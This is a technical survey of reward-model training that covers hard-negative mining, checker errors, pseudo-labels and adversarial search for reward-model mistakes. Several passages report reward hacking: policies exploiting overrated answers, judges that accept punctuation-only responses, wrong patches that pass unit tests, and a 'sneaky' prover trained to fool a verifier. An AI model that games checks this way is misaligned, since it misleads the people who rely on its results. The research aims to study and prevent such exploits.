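The table also assumes that a checker has judged all six answers. If the budget covers only two labels, labelling the two highest-scored answers yields one usable pair with a weight of 0.57. Two answers picked at random form a right-and-wrong pair in 9 cases out of 15, and the expected weight is 0.24. But if the top two answers had both been right, labelling them would have produced no pair.

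### Convincing wrong answers

The best-known use of the highest-scored-wrong rule is in OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step*. To train a process reward model, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) wanted people to label every step of many mathematical solutions. Such labels are expensive, but a program can easily check final answers, so they sampled many solutions to each problem, kept those with a wrong final answer, and showed labellers the ones that their current reward model rated highest, which they called "convincing". A wrong final answer means that the solution contains a mistake, and a high score means that the reward model has probably missed it.

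Agrawal and colleagues found that only 14.2% of the solutions in the resulting dataset, PRM800K, are correct, but 73.1% of the steps are, because a convincing wrong solution goes wrong late or in only one place.

Lightman and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the human labelling with a different selection rule, so they ran a smaller comparison in which their largest reward model supplied the labels. They trained a small selector on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 solutions per problem. For the training set, they chose 80% of the solutions from those with wrong answers and 20% from all that remained, right or wrong, in each case taking the ones the selector rated most convincing. They estimated from the slopes of lines fitted to the results that this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions uniformly at random.

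People who recommend hard negatives often have this large gain in mind, but it comes from one round of selection by a fixed selector. The largest selected dataset, with 200 solutions per problem, fell slightly below the trend, and Lightman and colleagues suspect that selecting a fifth of the pool left too little variety. They also tried retraining the selector on the accumulated labels during collection, which is much closer to a mining loop. The process became unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better than those from the fixed selector.

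### Other comparisons at equal cost

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, tested selecting solutions by uncertainty instead of high scores. Their method, ActPRM, adds many small output layers to one shared language model. The layers start from different random values, so their disagreement approximates that of a full ensemble while using less compute. ActPRM sends a solution for labelling only if, at any step up to the first predicted mistake, the layers' average confidence is below 95% or the standard deviation of their predictions is above 0.005.

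The pool held 100,000 solutions, labelled by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. With half of the labelling budget, ActPRM reached an F1 score of 0.673 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. This matched the score from training on the whole pool and beat random selection with the same budget by 3.3%. Selecting solutions by both low confidence and disagreement worked better than using either alone. Duan and colleagues used ProcessBench itself to choose the two thresholds from twelve combinations, which slightly inflates the F1 score, but most of the other combinations also beat random selection.

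By the end, ActPRM had labelled 62.5% of the pool and scored 0.680. A rule that keeps this much of the data mostly filters out easy solutions. So the experiment supports dropping pairs that the reward model already ranks confidently, but it provides much less evidence on whether to concentrate on the hardest ones.

Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026) chose negatives more selectively in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a direct alignment algorithm, so the pairs trained the policy itself. The DPO loss has the same sigmoid form as the reward-model loss, with changes in the policy's log-probabilities in place of scores, so the same gradient weights apply. An automatic verifier selected about 10,000 pairs from about 600,000 sampled solutions, keeping pairs in which the rejected solution was moderately wrong and discarding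 hopeless attempts and trivially correct ones.

In one of their examples, John buys four notebooks at $3 each, gets 10% off, and pays with a $20 bill. The chosen solution calculates a total of $10.80 and change of $9.20. The rejected solution also calculates $10.80, but then subtracts the undiscounted $12 from $20 and gives $8 as the answer.

Lu and colleagues compared training on these pairs with training on random ones, using three 1.5-billion-parameter models and the same number of steps. The models scored higher on both test sets when trained on the selected pairs, by 2.4 to 3.0 points on MATH and 1.6 to 3.0 points on the easier GSM8K. Training on random pairs made all three models slightly worse on MATH than before DPO.

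The result is consistent, but hardness may not explain all of it. The verifier also checked the reasoning of the chosen solutions, whereas the random pairs were judged by final answers alone, so some of their chosen solutions probably reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Lu and colleagues also gave the selected pairs different weights in the loss. Comparing at equal training steps also leaves out the time spent scoring solutions. At the reported 0.6 seconds per solution, scoring the whole pool would take about 100 hours of processor time.

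### Why not train only on hard negatives?

The training set should include some easy pairs, even though the worst-ranked pairs have the largest gradient weights. One reason is that the loss has no term for responses outside the set. Suppose the reward model trains only on the pair scoring 1.8 and 2.1. The score of the wrong answer at −1.6 could then rise as a side effect, and if it rises far enough, the policy will start producing answers like it. Easy pairs have almost no gradient while the reward model ranks them correctly, but their weight grows as soon as it stops doing so. A few of them in each batch therefore guard against forgetting while taking up little of the batch.

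Using scores to select only the wrong answer in each pair causes a different problem. Convincing wrong answers tend to be fluent and tidy, so if the right answers are sampled at random and some are clumsy, the reward model can lower its loss by penalizing tidiness. The smallest-margin pair in the table, a right answer at −0.3 and a wrong one at 2.1, carries this risk. Selecting the right answer by its score as well, as in the pair at 1.8 and 2.1, reduces the risk.

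There is little direct evidence on what share of negatives should be hard. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) tests different shares in a related problem, where a language-model judge ranks a list of candidates that includes eight negatives, and the ranking provides a training reward. Raising the number of hard negatives from two to four gave most of the improvement on every task. Raising it to six gave no further gain and made most results slightly worse. The paper attributes this to its measure of hardness, which relies on text embeddings and becomes unreliable when used to select that many negatives. If so, the best share depends on how good the selector is, and half is only a reasonable starting point.

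The order of training pairs seems to matter less than their mixture. PRISM introduces easy pairs first and hard ones later, which raised its score on PRMBench, a test of step-level judgement, from 67.0 to 67.3 in the only comparison where nothing else changed. Li and colleagues tried both easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy orders, and neither changed benchmark accuracy by more than 1.4 points.

### Building negatives instead of finding them

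On an easy problem, the policy may get every attempt right, so sampling doesn't always produce a good negative. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) sample four wrong final answers per problem from a language model. If the model keeps answering correctly, they make wrong answers by swapping an operator or flipping a sign.

Their method, CPMI, uses these wrong answers to label the steps of a solution, not as rejected responses. For each step, it measures how much the step raises the log-probability of the correct answer and subtracts the average rise for the wrong answers. If a step raises the correct answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 (a log-probability rise of 0.69) and a tempting wrong answer's from 0.1 to 0.3 (a rise of 1.10), the step scores −0.41, even though it doubles the correct answer's probability.

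An ablation shows that the wrong answers are essential. Lee and colleagues measured the probability that the trained reward model scores a right step above a wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. The probability was 0.419 with only the correct-answer term, 0.725 with only the wrong-answer term, and 0.765 with both. One wrong answer per problem worked about as well as four, and gave the best accuracy on one mathematics test. They suggest that averaging over more answers dilutes the hardest one. But they never compared plausible wrong answers with arbitrary ones, so the ablation doesn't show whether negatives need to be hard.

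PRISM takes its extra negatives from later in the same solution. Given the first few steps towards solving a quadratic equation, it treats the final root as a bad next step because it comes too early. Agrawal and colleagues rejected steps from other problems as too easy, edited steps because they may contain artefacts, and adversarial generation because it needs extra computing and checking. Using later steps needs neither, and it expanded about 26,000 pairs from PRM800K to about 220,000. But the labels are debatable, because competent solvers often skip steps and PRISM would teach the reward model to penalise that.

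Agrawal and colleagues concentrate on wrong steps that get high scores because of what these do to best-of-$n$ sampling. Suppose a reward model simply accepts or rejects each response. Let $p$ be the share of responses that are right, $a$ the share of wrong ones it accepts, and $b$ the share of right ones it rejects. With many samples, the probability that the selected response is right approaches

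$$\frac{p\,(1-b)}{p\,(1-b) + (1-p)\,a}$$

If $a$ is zero, the limit is 1 whatever the value of $b$, and rejecting good responses only means drawing more samples. If $a$ is above zero, no number of samples makes up for it. Their tests on PRMBench report both kinds of error, here for single steps:

| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 69.3% | 4.3% |
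| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs, easy to hard | 60.6% | 7.2% |
| Step-by-step loss, 132,000 pairs with lookahead | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| PRISM (pairwise loss, 132,000 pairs with lookahead, easy to hard) | 47.1% | 12.7% |

If whole responses had the same error rates as steps, and 30% of responses were correct, the limit would rise from 0.37 to 0.44. Part of the change comes from greater strictness, since PRISM also rejects three times as many correct steps. How much lookahead contributed is also unclear from the table, because PRISM trained on eleven times as many pairs as the smaller runs, and no run used as many randomly chosen negatives. Accuracy on ProcessBench hardly changed, with F1 going from 81.8 to 82.4 on GSM8K problems and from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench problems. A small policy trained with PRISM improved from 31.2% to 42.5% on GSM8K,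 but the changes on harder sets were small and mixed.

PRISM also discards every pair that the current reward model misranks, on the grounds that such pairs are too difficult to learn from reliably. This filter would remove all three pairs in the six-rollout example that contain the wrong answer scored 2.1, the answer that policy training would reinforce most. The filter may be sensible for noisy step labels, but it removes the main evidence for correcting errors that a policy already exploits.

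Agents produce longer outputs, so a negative can go wrong in more places. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built Plan-RewardBench, a test set of 1,171 pairs of agent trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of a task, including the agent's messages, its tool calls and the tools' replies. About 70% of the trajectories are natural attempts by various models, 22% come from perturbations, and 8% come from rules that inject a predefined failure, such as exceeding the user's budget or repeating a failed call unchanged.

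The near-misses are made from top-scoring trajectories. A language model changes one thing in the agent's visible text, for example by making it follow a constraint that the user has since withdrawn, and leaves the tool calls and the tools' replies unchanged. Wang and colleagues discard an edit if it accidentally contradicts a tool's reply, changes the user's request, or alters length or formatting enough to reveal which trajectory was rejected. In most categories the chosen and rejected trajectories have almost the same average length, such as 4,340 and 4,355 tokens for difficult single-turn planning. In the safety category, however, chosen trajectories average 1,219 tokens and rejected ones 2,233, so a reward model could score well there by preferring short answers.

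Even the best evaluator that Wang and colleagues tested chose correctly on only 70% of these pairs, where guessing would give 50%. But the pairs were built to be hard for judges in general, whereas a mining loop needs responses that its own reward model overrates, and these may be different. Plan-RewardBench is also a test set, and Wang and colleagues didn't train reward models on different kinds of negatives to see which worked best.

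### Edits that leave a trace

Minimal edits look ideal for the gradient because everything except the error cancels out. Li and colleagues tested this with reward models that score image captions. They took captions from the web and changed one fact in each, for example replacing the red fence in "two brown horses beside a red fence" with a blue one. Reward models trained on these edits transferred well to standard benchmarks. When the negatives were captions of other images, the reward model reached 99% accuracy in training but then did worse on the benchmark than the same model with no reward training. Matching a caption to the right picture was easy, and it taught the reward model to rely on length and style.

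The same group also trained a reward model with human captions as the chosen responses and the policy's captions of the same images as the rejected ones. It got only 36% on a two-way benchmark, below chance, and gave higher scores to captions that described things not in the picture. The two sets of captions differed in author, length and style as well as accuracy, and the reward model learned all of these differences. When a mining loop pairs a hard negative with a better response, both should therefore come from the same policy where possible.

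Even careful edits leave something to recognise. In an idealised version of the training, Li and colleagues prove that the best possible score for a response $y$ is, up to scaling,

$$s^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + C$$

where $p$ is the distribution of good responses, $q$ is the distribution of edited ones, and $C$ is a constant. The score measures how unlike an edit a response looks, and contains no term for how wrong it is. Suppose the edits only ever change colours. A caption with the wrong colour might be ten times as common among edits as among real captions, which gives it a score of −2.3 plus the constant. A caption that invents a dog might be equally rare in both, and then it scores 0 plus the constant. The reward model prefers the invented dog, although both captions are wrong.

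Several methods try to limit such traces. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses symbolic verification to build flawed chains of reasoning with controlled errors, so that the error is known and the rest of the chain is consistent with it. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), which trains a model to write plausible wrong solutions, gives the lowest possible reward to any output in the wrong format. Otherwise the model could be wrong simply by leaving out the final answer or breaking the required tags, and those negatives would be trivial to spot. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) rewrite responses during training without changing their meaning and measure how far the margin moves. If it moves a lot, the reward model is relying on surface features for that pair, so they give the pair less weight. This can counteract mining by gradient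 weight alone, which would keep such a pair if its margin were small.

Li and colleagues' formula also suggests making $q$ the distribution of the policy's own mistakes, a more direct remedy. They sampled sets of captions from the policy, labeled them with automatic verifiers, and retrained the reward model on the resulting pairs. Choosing among the policy's captions with the new reward model cut the rate of captions mentioning absent objects by 5.1 points compared with the policy's ordinary output. For generated images, the same procedure raised the share that passed the verifiers by 5.4 points. Yet the retrained reward model scored lower than its predecessor on every reward-model benchmark, so choosing negatives by benchmark accuracy would have favored keeping the edits.

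## How can mined outputs be labelled without teaching new errors?

Among the outputs a checker rejects, those the reward model scores highest are the most likely to be good answers rejected by mistake. A mining loop selects these same outputs. If it relies on the checker alone, it trains the reward model to score good answers lower, and policy training then discourages those answers.

### Why the best-looking negatives are often good answers

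Counts in *Cooper* give an idea of how large the problem can be. Math-Verify is a rule-based checker that extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with a reference answer. On 1,098 mathematical answers from VerifyBench, half of them correct, it gave these verdicts:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 345 | 204 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 534 |

Of the 738 answers that Math-Verify rejected, 204 (28%) were correct. Suppose that a reward model gives high scores to 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. It would give high scores to about 184 of the 204 correct answers and about 53 of the 534 wrong ones, so correct answers would make up about 77% of the high-scoring rejections.

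In terms of odds, the calculation is

$$\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{wrong}} = \frac{204}{534} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 3.4$$

The second fraction measures how well the reward model separates correct answers from wrong ones, so a better reward model makes the problem worse. If it gave high scores to 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, 88% of the high-scoring rejections would be correct. Mining is safer when the policy has already learned to exploit the reward model. If half of the wrong answers scored highly, the correct share would fall to 41%.

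The first fraction depends on how often the policy succeeds. With Math-Verify's error rates and the original reward model, 97% of the high-scoring rejections would be correct on a problem that the policy solves nine times in ten, and 28% on one that it solves one time in ten. This favours mining on problems that the policy usually fails. But error rates also vary with difficulty. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a checker used without reference answers that rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

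The 77% figure assumes that the reward model scores correct answers just as highly when Math-Verify rejects them as when it accepts them. The true share may be lower, because an unusual format that causes Math-Verify to reject a correct answer could also lower the reward model's score. But a much smaller share would still do damage. Suppose a string-matching checker accepts a solution that ends in "1/2" and rejects an equally good one that ends in "0.5". The features the two solutions share largely cancel out of the gradient, so the reward model learns to score decimals lower.

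Researchers who mine negatives for passage retrieval had the same problem earlier. *RocketQA* (2020) reports a manual check, for 100 questions, of top-ranked passages that had not been labelled relevant. About 70% of them were relevant or nearly so. For the question of how many kilohertz are in a megahertz, one such passage explained that 0.005 megahertz is 5 kilohertz. For one query examined in *Hard Negatives or False Negatives* (2022), 45 of the top 50 results were relevant.

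Training on these passages as negatives cut RocketQA's score on a standard search test from 0.333 to 0.260. When a slower and more accurate model first removed the doubtful ones, the score rose to 0.364. Xiong and colleagues, however, improved their retriever on the same test with unfiltered negatives. RocketQA started from a stronger baseline and already had thousands of random negatives per question, so hard negatives may have had less to add.

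### Comparing label sources

| Label source | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| People | Highest | Disagreements and mistakes |
| Rule-based answer checker | Almost nothing | Rejects correct answers in unexpected formats |
| Stronger model as judge | At least one model call per response | Often accepts wrong answers, but some judges are too strict |
| Agreement between two sources | Both sources, plus the discarded responses | Loses contested responses and keeps shared mistakes |
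| Pseudo-labels from the reward model | Little beyond sampling and scoring | Repeats the reward model's own mistakes |

Other sources of labels are usually judged against human labels, but these are far from perfect. InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with one another, and Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the step labels in PRM800K are wrong.

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by being too strict. In results collected by Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the mathematics answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science. *TinyV* (2025) traces most of these false rejections to ordinary words in the response or the reference answer. Strictness also depends on settings. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same rewritten answers,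 all mathematically identical to the reference.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers as the policy gets stronger. A checker that was adequate in the first round of mining may therefore produce more false negatives in later rounds.

Rules can also be too lenient. A checker examined in *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, because its tolerance grows with the size of the number. Unit tests for code also often miss mistakes. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, for 28.5% of the software tasks sampled, an attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

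Judge models handle unusual formats better. On the same 1,098 answers, the small language model Qwen3-4B accepted 543 of the 549 correct ones, and only 6 of the 497 answers it rejected were correct. With the same hypothetical reward model as before, about 10% of the high-scoring rejected answers would be correct, compared with 77% for Math-Verify. However, 58 of the 601 answers Qwen3-4B accepted were wrong, compared with 15 of Math-Verify's 360. Cooper therefore takes the good responses for its reward-model updates from those the rule accepts.

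These error rates don't apply to every judge. On another mathematics test that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language-model judge accepted 34% of wrong answers and rejected 16% of correct ones. In a separate test, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model used as a checker, accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. Some judges also approve responses that contain only a punctuation mark, which a policy can learn to exploit.

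Requiring two sources to agree removes many errors. To build the dataset for its initial reward model, Cooper kept only the solutions on which Math-Verify and Qwen3-4B gave the same verdict, 58,700 of about 65,000. But the discarded tenth is a biased sample. Based on the VerifyBench counts, this filter would discard at least 198 of the 549 correct answers, nearly all of those that Math-Verify wrongly rejects, so the reward model would rarely see a good answer in an unusual format.

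Agreement also fails to catch mistakes that both sources make. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models shared so many errors that they counted as only about two independent votes. A rule and a judge that fail for different reasons are probably a better pair than two similar judges.

### Labels from the reward model itself

The cheapest option is to have a model generate labels, called pseudo-labels, and train on them as if they were real. Lang, Huang and Li (2024) made an early attempt to do this for policy outputs in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, with a method called Reward Learning on Policy (RLP). They first trained a reward model and a policy in the usual way, then sampled ten responses to each instruction from the policy and grouped those with the same meaning.

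If the largest group contained at least half of the responses, they used its highest-scoring member as the chosen response and a random response from another group as the rejected one. They added these pairs to the human preference data, retrained the reward model, and trained a policy again from the original fine-tuned model. So the label comes mainly from a majority vote among the policy's own responses, and the reward model is used only to pick a member of the winning group.

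With LLaMA-7B as the base model, the share of responses that simulated annotators preferred to those of an older OpenAI model rose from 46.8% with ordinary PPO to 50.2%. In a separate experiment with human preferences and human judges, it rose from 55.1% to 57.4%. These are modest gains, and the labels behind them were poor. The simulated annotators agreed with only 59% of them, where guessing would give 50%:

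| Source of the pseudo-labels | Label accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy judges two responses | 52% | 46.0% |
| Largest group, whatever its size | 55% | 48.7% |
| Reward model ranks two responses | 56% | 48.9% |
| Largest group with at least half the responses | 59% | 50.2% |

More accurate labels tended to accompany better policies, and labels little better than chance left the policy slightly worse than PPO. However, a version that Lang and colleagues trained to represent the policy's responses without labelling them reached 49.1%, so much of the improvement may come from exposing the reward model to new text. The chosen responses averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449, so the labels may also have strengthened a preference for length.

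RLP did less well in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which used it as a baseline. In summarisation it scored 57.1% against PPO's 62.9% with Pythia 1B, and 72.8% against 80.5% with Qwen 2.5 1.5B. On the chatbot task it beat PPO with Pythia, 23.6% to 21.3%, but lost with Qwen, 60.8% to 66.1%. The comparison isn't quite fair to RLP, because the paper used its own implementation and, in summarisation, trained it on 200,000 samples instead of PPO's 300,000. RLP's results with Pythia also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points.

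Lang and colleagues found that open-ended instructions, such as describing one's day in five words, tend to fall below the threshold of one half because good responses differ in meaning. Pseudo-labels of this kind are therefore scarcest for tasks where rule-based checkers are also of little use.

A majority vote is better at identifying wrong answers than right ones. In one policy-training study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority answer was right for only 37% of problems at the start, yet 92% of the resulting rewards were correct, because most wrong answers also differed from the wrong majority answer. In another study, though, the share of correct rewards fell from roughly 80% to 48% over about 260 training steps, while the reward kept rising. A loop that relies on the same source cannot detect that the majority has become wrong.

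### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Checkers also accept responses that they should reject. In *ContextRL*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images and looked for responses that reached the right final answer through faulty reasoning. In one example, the model correctly answered that a picture showed four horses, but it had missed one horse and invented another behind a fence.

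About 20,600 of roughly 230,000 responses (8.9%) had correct final answers but faulty reasoning. A response counted as faulty only if it failed with two judges that could see a full worked solution, the 32-billion-parameter and 235-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. People examined a random 1,000 of the flagged responses and confirmed errors in 95.8%. If the other rejected responses had wrong final answers, a checker that looks only at final answers would have accepted about 133,000 responses, 15% of them with faulty reasoning.

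Whether these labels are wrong depends on what the gold reward measures. If it measures only the final answer, the horse response should get full marks. If it also measures the reasoning, using that response as the chosen one in a preference pair trains the reward model to give high scores to invented evidence.

The judge's information made a large difference to how many of these responses it caught:

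| Judge | No reference | Final answer | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 46% | 50% | 82% |
| 235 billion parameters | 51% | 55% | 82% |

Giving the judge a full solution helped far more than using a judge seven times the size. The comparison favours full solutions, though, because the test set contains only responses that judges with full solutions had already rejected, which leaves out the faulty responses those judges missed.

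Policy training provides better evidence. When the same researchers gave the judge only the final answer instead of the full solution, the policy's average score over eight benchmarks fell from 66.7 to 64.7. In another experiment, they fine-tuned the policy on 50,000 responses and varied the share with faulty reasoning. Raising that share from zero to 30% lowered one mathematics score from 63.1 to 61.3 but made almost no difference on some perception tests. They did not train a reward model on these labels, so the harm in a mining loop could be larger or smaller.

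### When the label depends on who wrote the text

Some training sets avoid checkers by treating human text as good and the policy's text as bad. This makes every good response from the policy a false negative. Li and colleagues tested the idea with the captioning reward model that scored below chance on a benchmark. When they used it to choose among 16 captions of each image, it did worse than random selection in all four settings. In one setting, 42.2% of the captions it chose mentioned absent objects, against 37.0% of captions picked at random.

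Li and colleagues explain that the reward model had learned to tell human writing from a model's. Under their formula for the optimal score, a caption scores lower if it contains a phrase that the policy uses more often than people do, whether or not the phrase is true of the picture. On a benchmark where models wrote both responses, this can easily lead the reward model to prefer the worse one.

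If both responses in a pair come from the same policy, the reward model can't use authorship as a clue to which is better. When Li and colleagues paired the policy's own captions with corrupted copies, the reward model's benchmark accuracy was 69%, compared with 36% for the human-versus-policy pairs. It could recognise a corrupted caption, but it was no better than random at choosing the most truthful of 16 uncorrupted captions from the policy. Selection improved only when automatic checkers labelled the policy's real successes and failures, so pairs from one policy still need accurate labels.

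### Second checks, score ceilings and soft labels

A second check is most useful on responses that score highly but fail the first check. In the Math-Verify example, there were about 237 of these, 184 of them correct. Suppose Qwen3-4B checks them with the error rates it had on VerifyBench, and its mistakes are unrelated to the other models' mistakes. About 50 would fail again, only 2 of them correct, so the share of false negatives would fall from 77% to 4%. This would take 237 judge calls. In practice, the mistakes will be related to some extent. A wrong answer that the reward model scores highly may also pass the judge's check, and the loop would then lose a real hard negative.

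Several experiments suggest that second checks help, although none of them retrained a reward model in a mining loop. TinyV uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck answers that a rule rejects. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised the trained policy's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%, but the TinyV paper didn't report how often the small model accepted wrong answers. Another combination of rules and a model gained 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

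A second check can also turn a false negative into a useful positive. *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a series of language-model judges to find relevant passages among the negatives for a search model and relabelled them as positives. This improved two search models by 0.7 to 1.4 points on BEIR, a collection of retrieval tests. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators much more often than the cheaper GPT-4o mini did, so it makes sense to reserve GPT-4o for the final decision.

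A score ceiling takes fewer resources because it needs no second judge. It excludes any negative that scores too close to the positive, because that negative is probably good. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which describes a set of models for searching page images, uses only negatives that score below 95% of the positive's score. *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2025) tuned three kinds of ceiling. The best settings were a fixed score of 0.6, 0.15 below the positive's score, and 90% of the positive's score.

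Only the second kind of ceiling, the margin, carries over to a Bradley-Terry reward model, because the model's scores have no fixed zero. If the chosen response scores 2, a 95% ceiling is 1.9, which is 0.1 below it. Adding 100 to every score for that prompt changes none of the model's preferences, but the ceiling becomes 96.9, which is 5.1 below the chosen response. A ceiling set as a margin would stay the same distance below the chosen response.

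Even then, a ceiling is a poor fit for mining because, like PRISM's filter, it would exclude the most overrated wrong answer in the earlier six-answer example. It makes more sense to use the ceiling to decide which rejected responses need a second check, and to discard only those that remain doubtful.

Soft labels keep doubtful pairs but reduce their influence. Let $\eta$ be the probability that the chosen response really is better, and $m$ the margin. The loss becomes

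$$-\eta\log\sigma(m) - (1-\eta)\log\sigma(-m)$$

which is smallest when $m = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. With an ordinary label, the loss on a single pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so a large reward model can become very confident about a mistake. With a soft label, the best margin is 2.2 for a pair that is 90% certain and only 0.36 for one that is 59% certain, the accuracy of RLP's pseudo-labels. Li and colleagues derive the same margin for ordinary labels that are right with probability $\eta$, averaged over many pairs. Soft labels are therefore most useful when the certainty varies and the loop can estimate it for each pair.

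A high-scoring answer that Math-Verify rejects has a 23% chance of actually being wrong. In the other 77% of cases, both answers in the pair are correct, and either could be the better one. That gives $\eta = 0.23 + 0.77/2 = 0.615$ and a best margin of about 0.47. The size of the gradient with respect to the margin is now the difference between $\eta$ and $\sigma(m)$. When the correct answer scores 1.8 and the rejected one 2.1, the gradient keeps its direction but shrinks from 0.57 to 0.19, a third of its original size.

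Gupta and Joshi describe some evidence for this approach from policy training. In one study, a checker was right about only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved. Weighting votes by its verdicts still beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using the same verdicts to discard answers made results worse. The weights help only if they roughly match the checker's error rate, which people can estimate by labelling a small sample of the policy's current outputs.

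When people label only part of the data, the choice of cases matters. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which a policy learned from its own majority votes and researchers obtained outside labels for 20% of the problems. Targeted labels prevented collapse, but labels for randomly chosen problems did not.

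## Can a second policy be trained to find the reward model's mistakes?

Yes, and it can find much worse mistakes than ordinary sampling does. A developer trains a separate language model, here called the search policy, to write hard negatives, then adds these responses to the preference data and discards the search policy. The main difficulty is knowing that the responses are bad when nobody has read them.

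### Why ordinary sampling finds few severe mistakes

Rollouts from the main policy contain only the errors it already makes. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to answers with a paragraph of gibberish in the middle, and the main policy writes such an answer once in ten million attempts. A mining round that samples 16 responses to each of 10,000 prompts has a 1.6% chance of including one.

Further training against the reward model makes overrated responses more likely, but it also makes good ones more likely. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, then looked for severe failures. On new prompts, only 1.3% of the policy's attempts combined an above-average score with very low quality. Many of the others were good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.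 Another problem with waiting for exploits to become common in the rollouts is that the main policy has already learned them by then. A separate policy used only to search for exploits can become useless as an assistant without harming anyone.

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts safety failures by whether the main policy would produce them. Ordinary rollouts will contain the harmful responses that the policy writes and the reward model approves, but only a dedicated search will reveal those that the reward model would approve but the policy doesn't write. Shang and colleagues' theorem implies that these unseen errors are less urgent in a short training run than in a long one.

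### Prover-verifier training

An earlier search of this kind used problems with known answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained one language model, the prover, to play two roles while solving grade-school math problems. A smaller model, the verifier, rated how convincing the solutions were. The prover was rewarded for convincing correct solutions in its "helpful" role and for convincing incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role.

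Each round began by training a fresh verifier on a mixture of solutions, half of them correct, from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to have a single subtle flaw, such as turning a sentence into the wrong equation. Every label came from the known answers, so the method doesn't extend to open-ended requests.

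### How Adv-RM searches

Bukharin and colleagues wanted a search that works without known answers. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models: a target, whose mistakes it looks for, and a comparison model, which stands in for a judge of quality. They rescale both models' scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The search policy then trains on the reward

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

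where $r_1$ is the target's score and $r_2$ the comparison model's. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to ordinary responses to the same prompt. The penalty $C$ is 25, and the weight $\lambda$ is 8, 10 or 12.

Three invented responses show why the formula needs both the weight and the threshold. Here $\lambda$ is 10 and $T(x)$ is 0.

| Response | Target's score | Comparison model's score | Difference | Search reward |
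|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2.0 |
| Bad but overrated | 0.5 | −2.0 | 2.5 | 20.5 |
| Bad and scored low | −0.5 | −3.0 | 2.5 | −25.5 |

A reward for disagreement alone would be the same for all three responses. The large weight favours the response that the comparison model scores low. Without the threshold, however, the third response would earn the highest reward, 29.5, even though the target already scores it below average.

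One round of Adv-RM has four steps:

1. Train the search policy on this reward, starting from the ordinary policy, and save the responses it writes along the way.
2. Keep a response only if the target scores it above $T(x)$ and its value of $r_1 - \lambda r_2$ has a z-score above 1.96. That means the value is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.
3. Pair each remaining response, as the rejected one, with an ordinary response to the same prompt that the target scores above average.
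4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.

In the next round, the search targets the new reward model. Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds, when the search no longer succeeded. Each round took about 224 GPU hours, as much as an ordinary RLHF run, so the two rounds tripled the total compute.

No person or checker labels the pairs. The labels depend on the comparison model's low score and on the assumption that a response so unlike the ordinary ones is probably poor. The z-score cutoff alone isn't strict, since about 2.5% of ordinary responses would pass it if the values were normally distributed.

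The pairing also makes authorship a clue to the label, because the ordinary policy writes every chosen response and the search policy writes every rejected one. Li and colleagues' captioning experiments showed how badly this can go. When Kirchner and colleagues changed the prover's reward to put being right or wrong ahead of being convincing, later verifiers became easier to fool for several rounds. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions had developed different styles, which the verifier could tell apart without checking the mathematics. In Adv-RM, adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the search policy's responses, and a recognisable style would have much the same effect.

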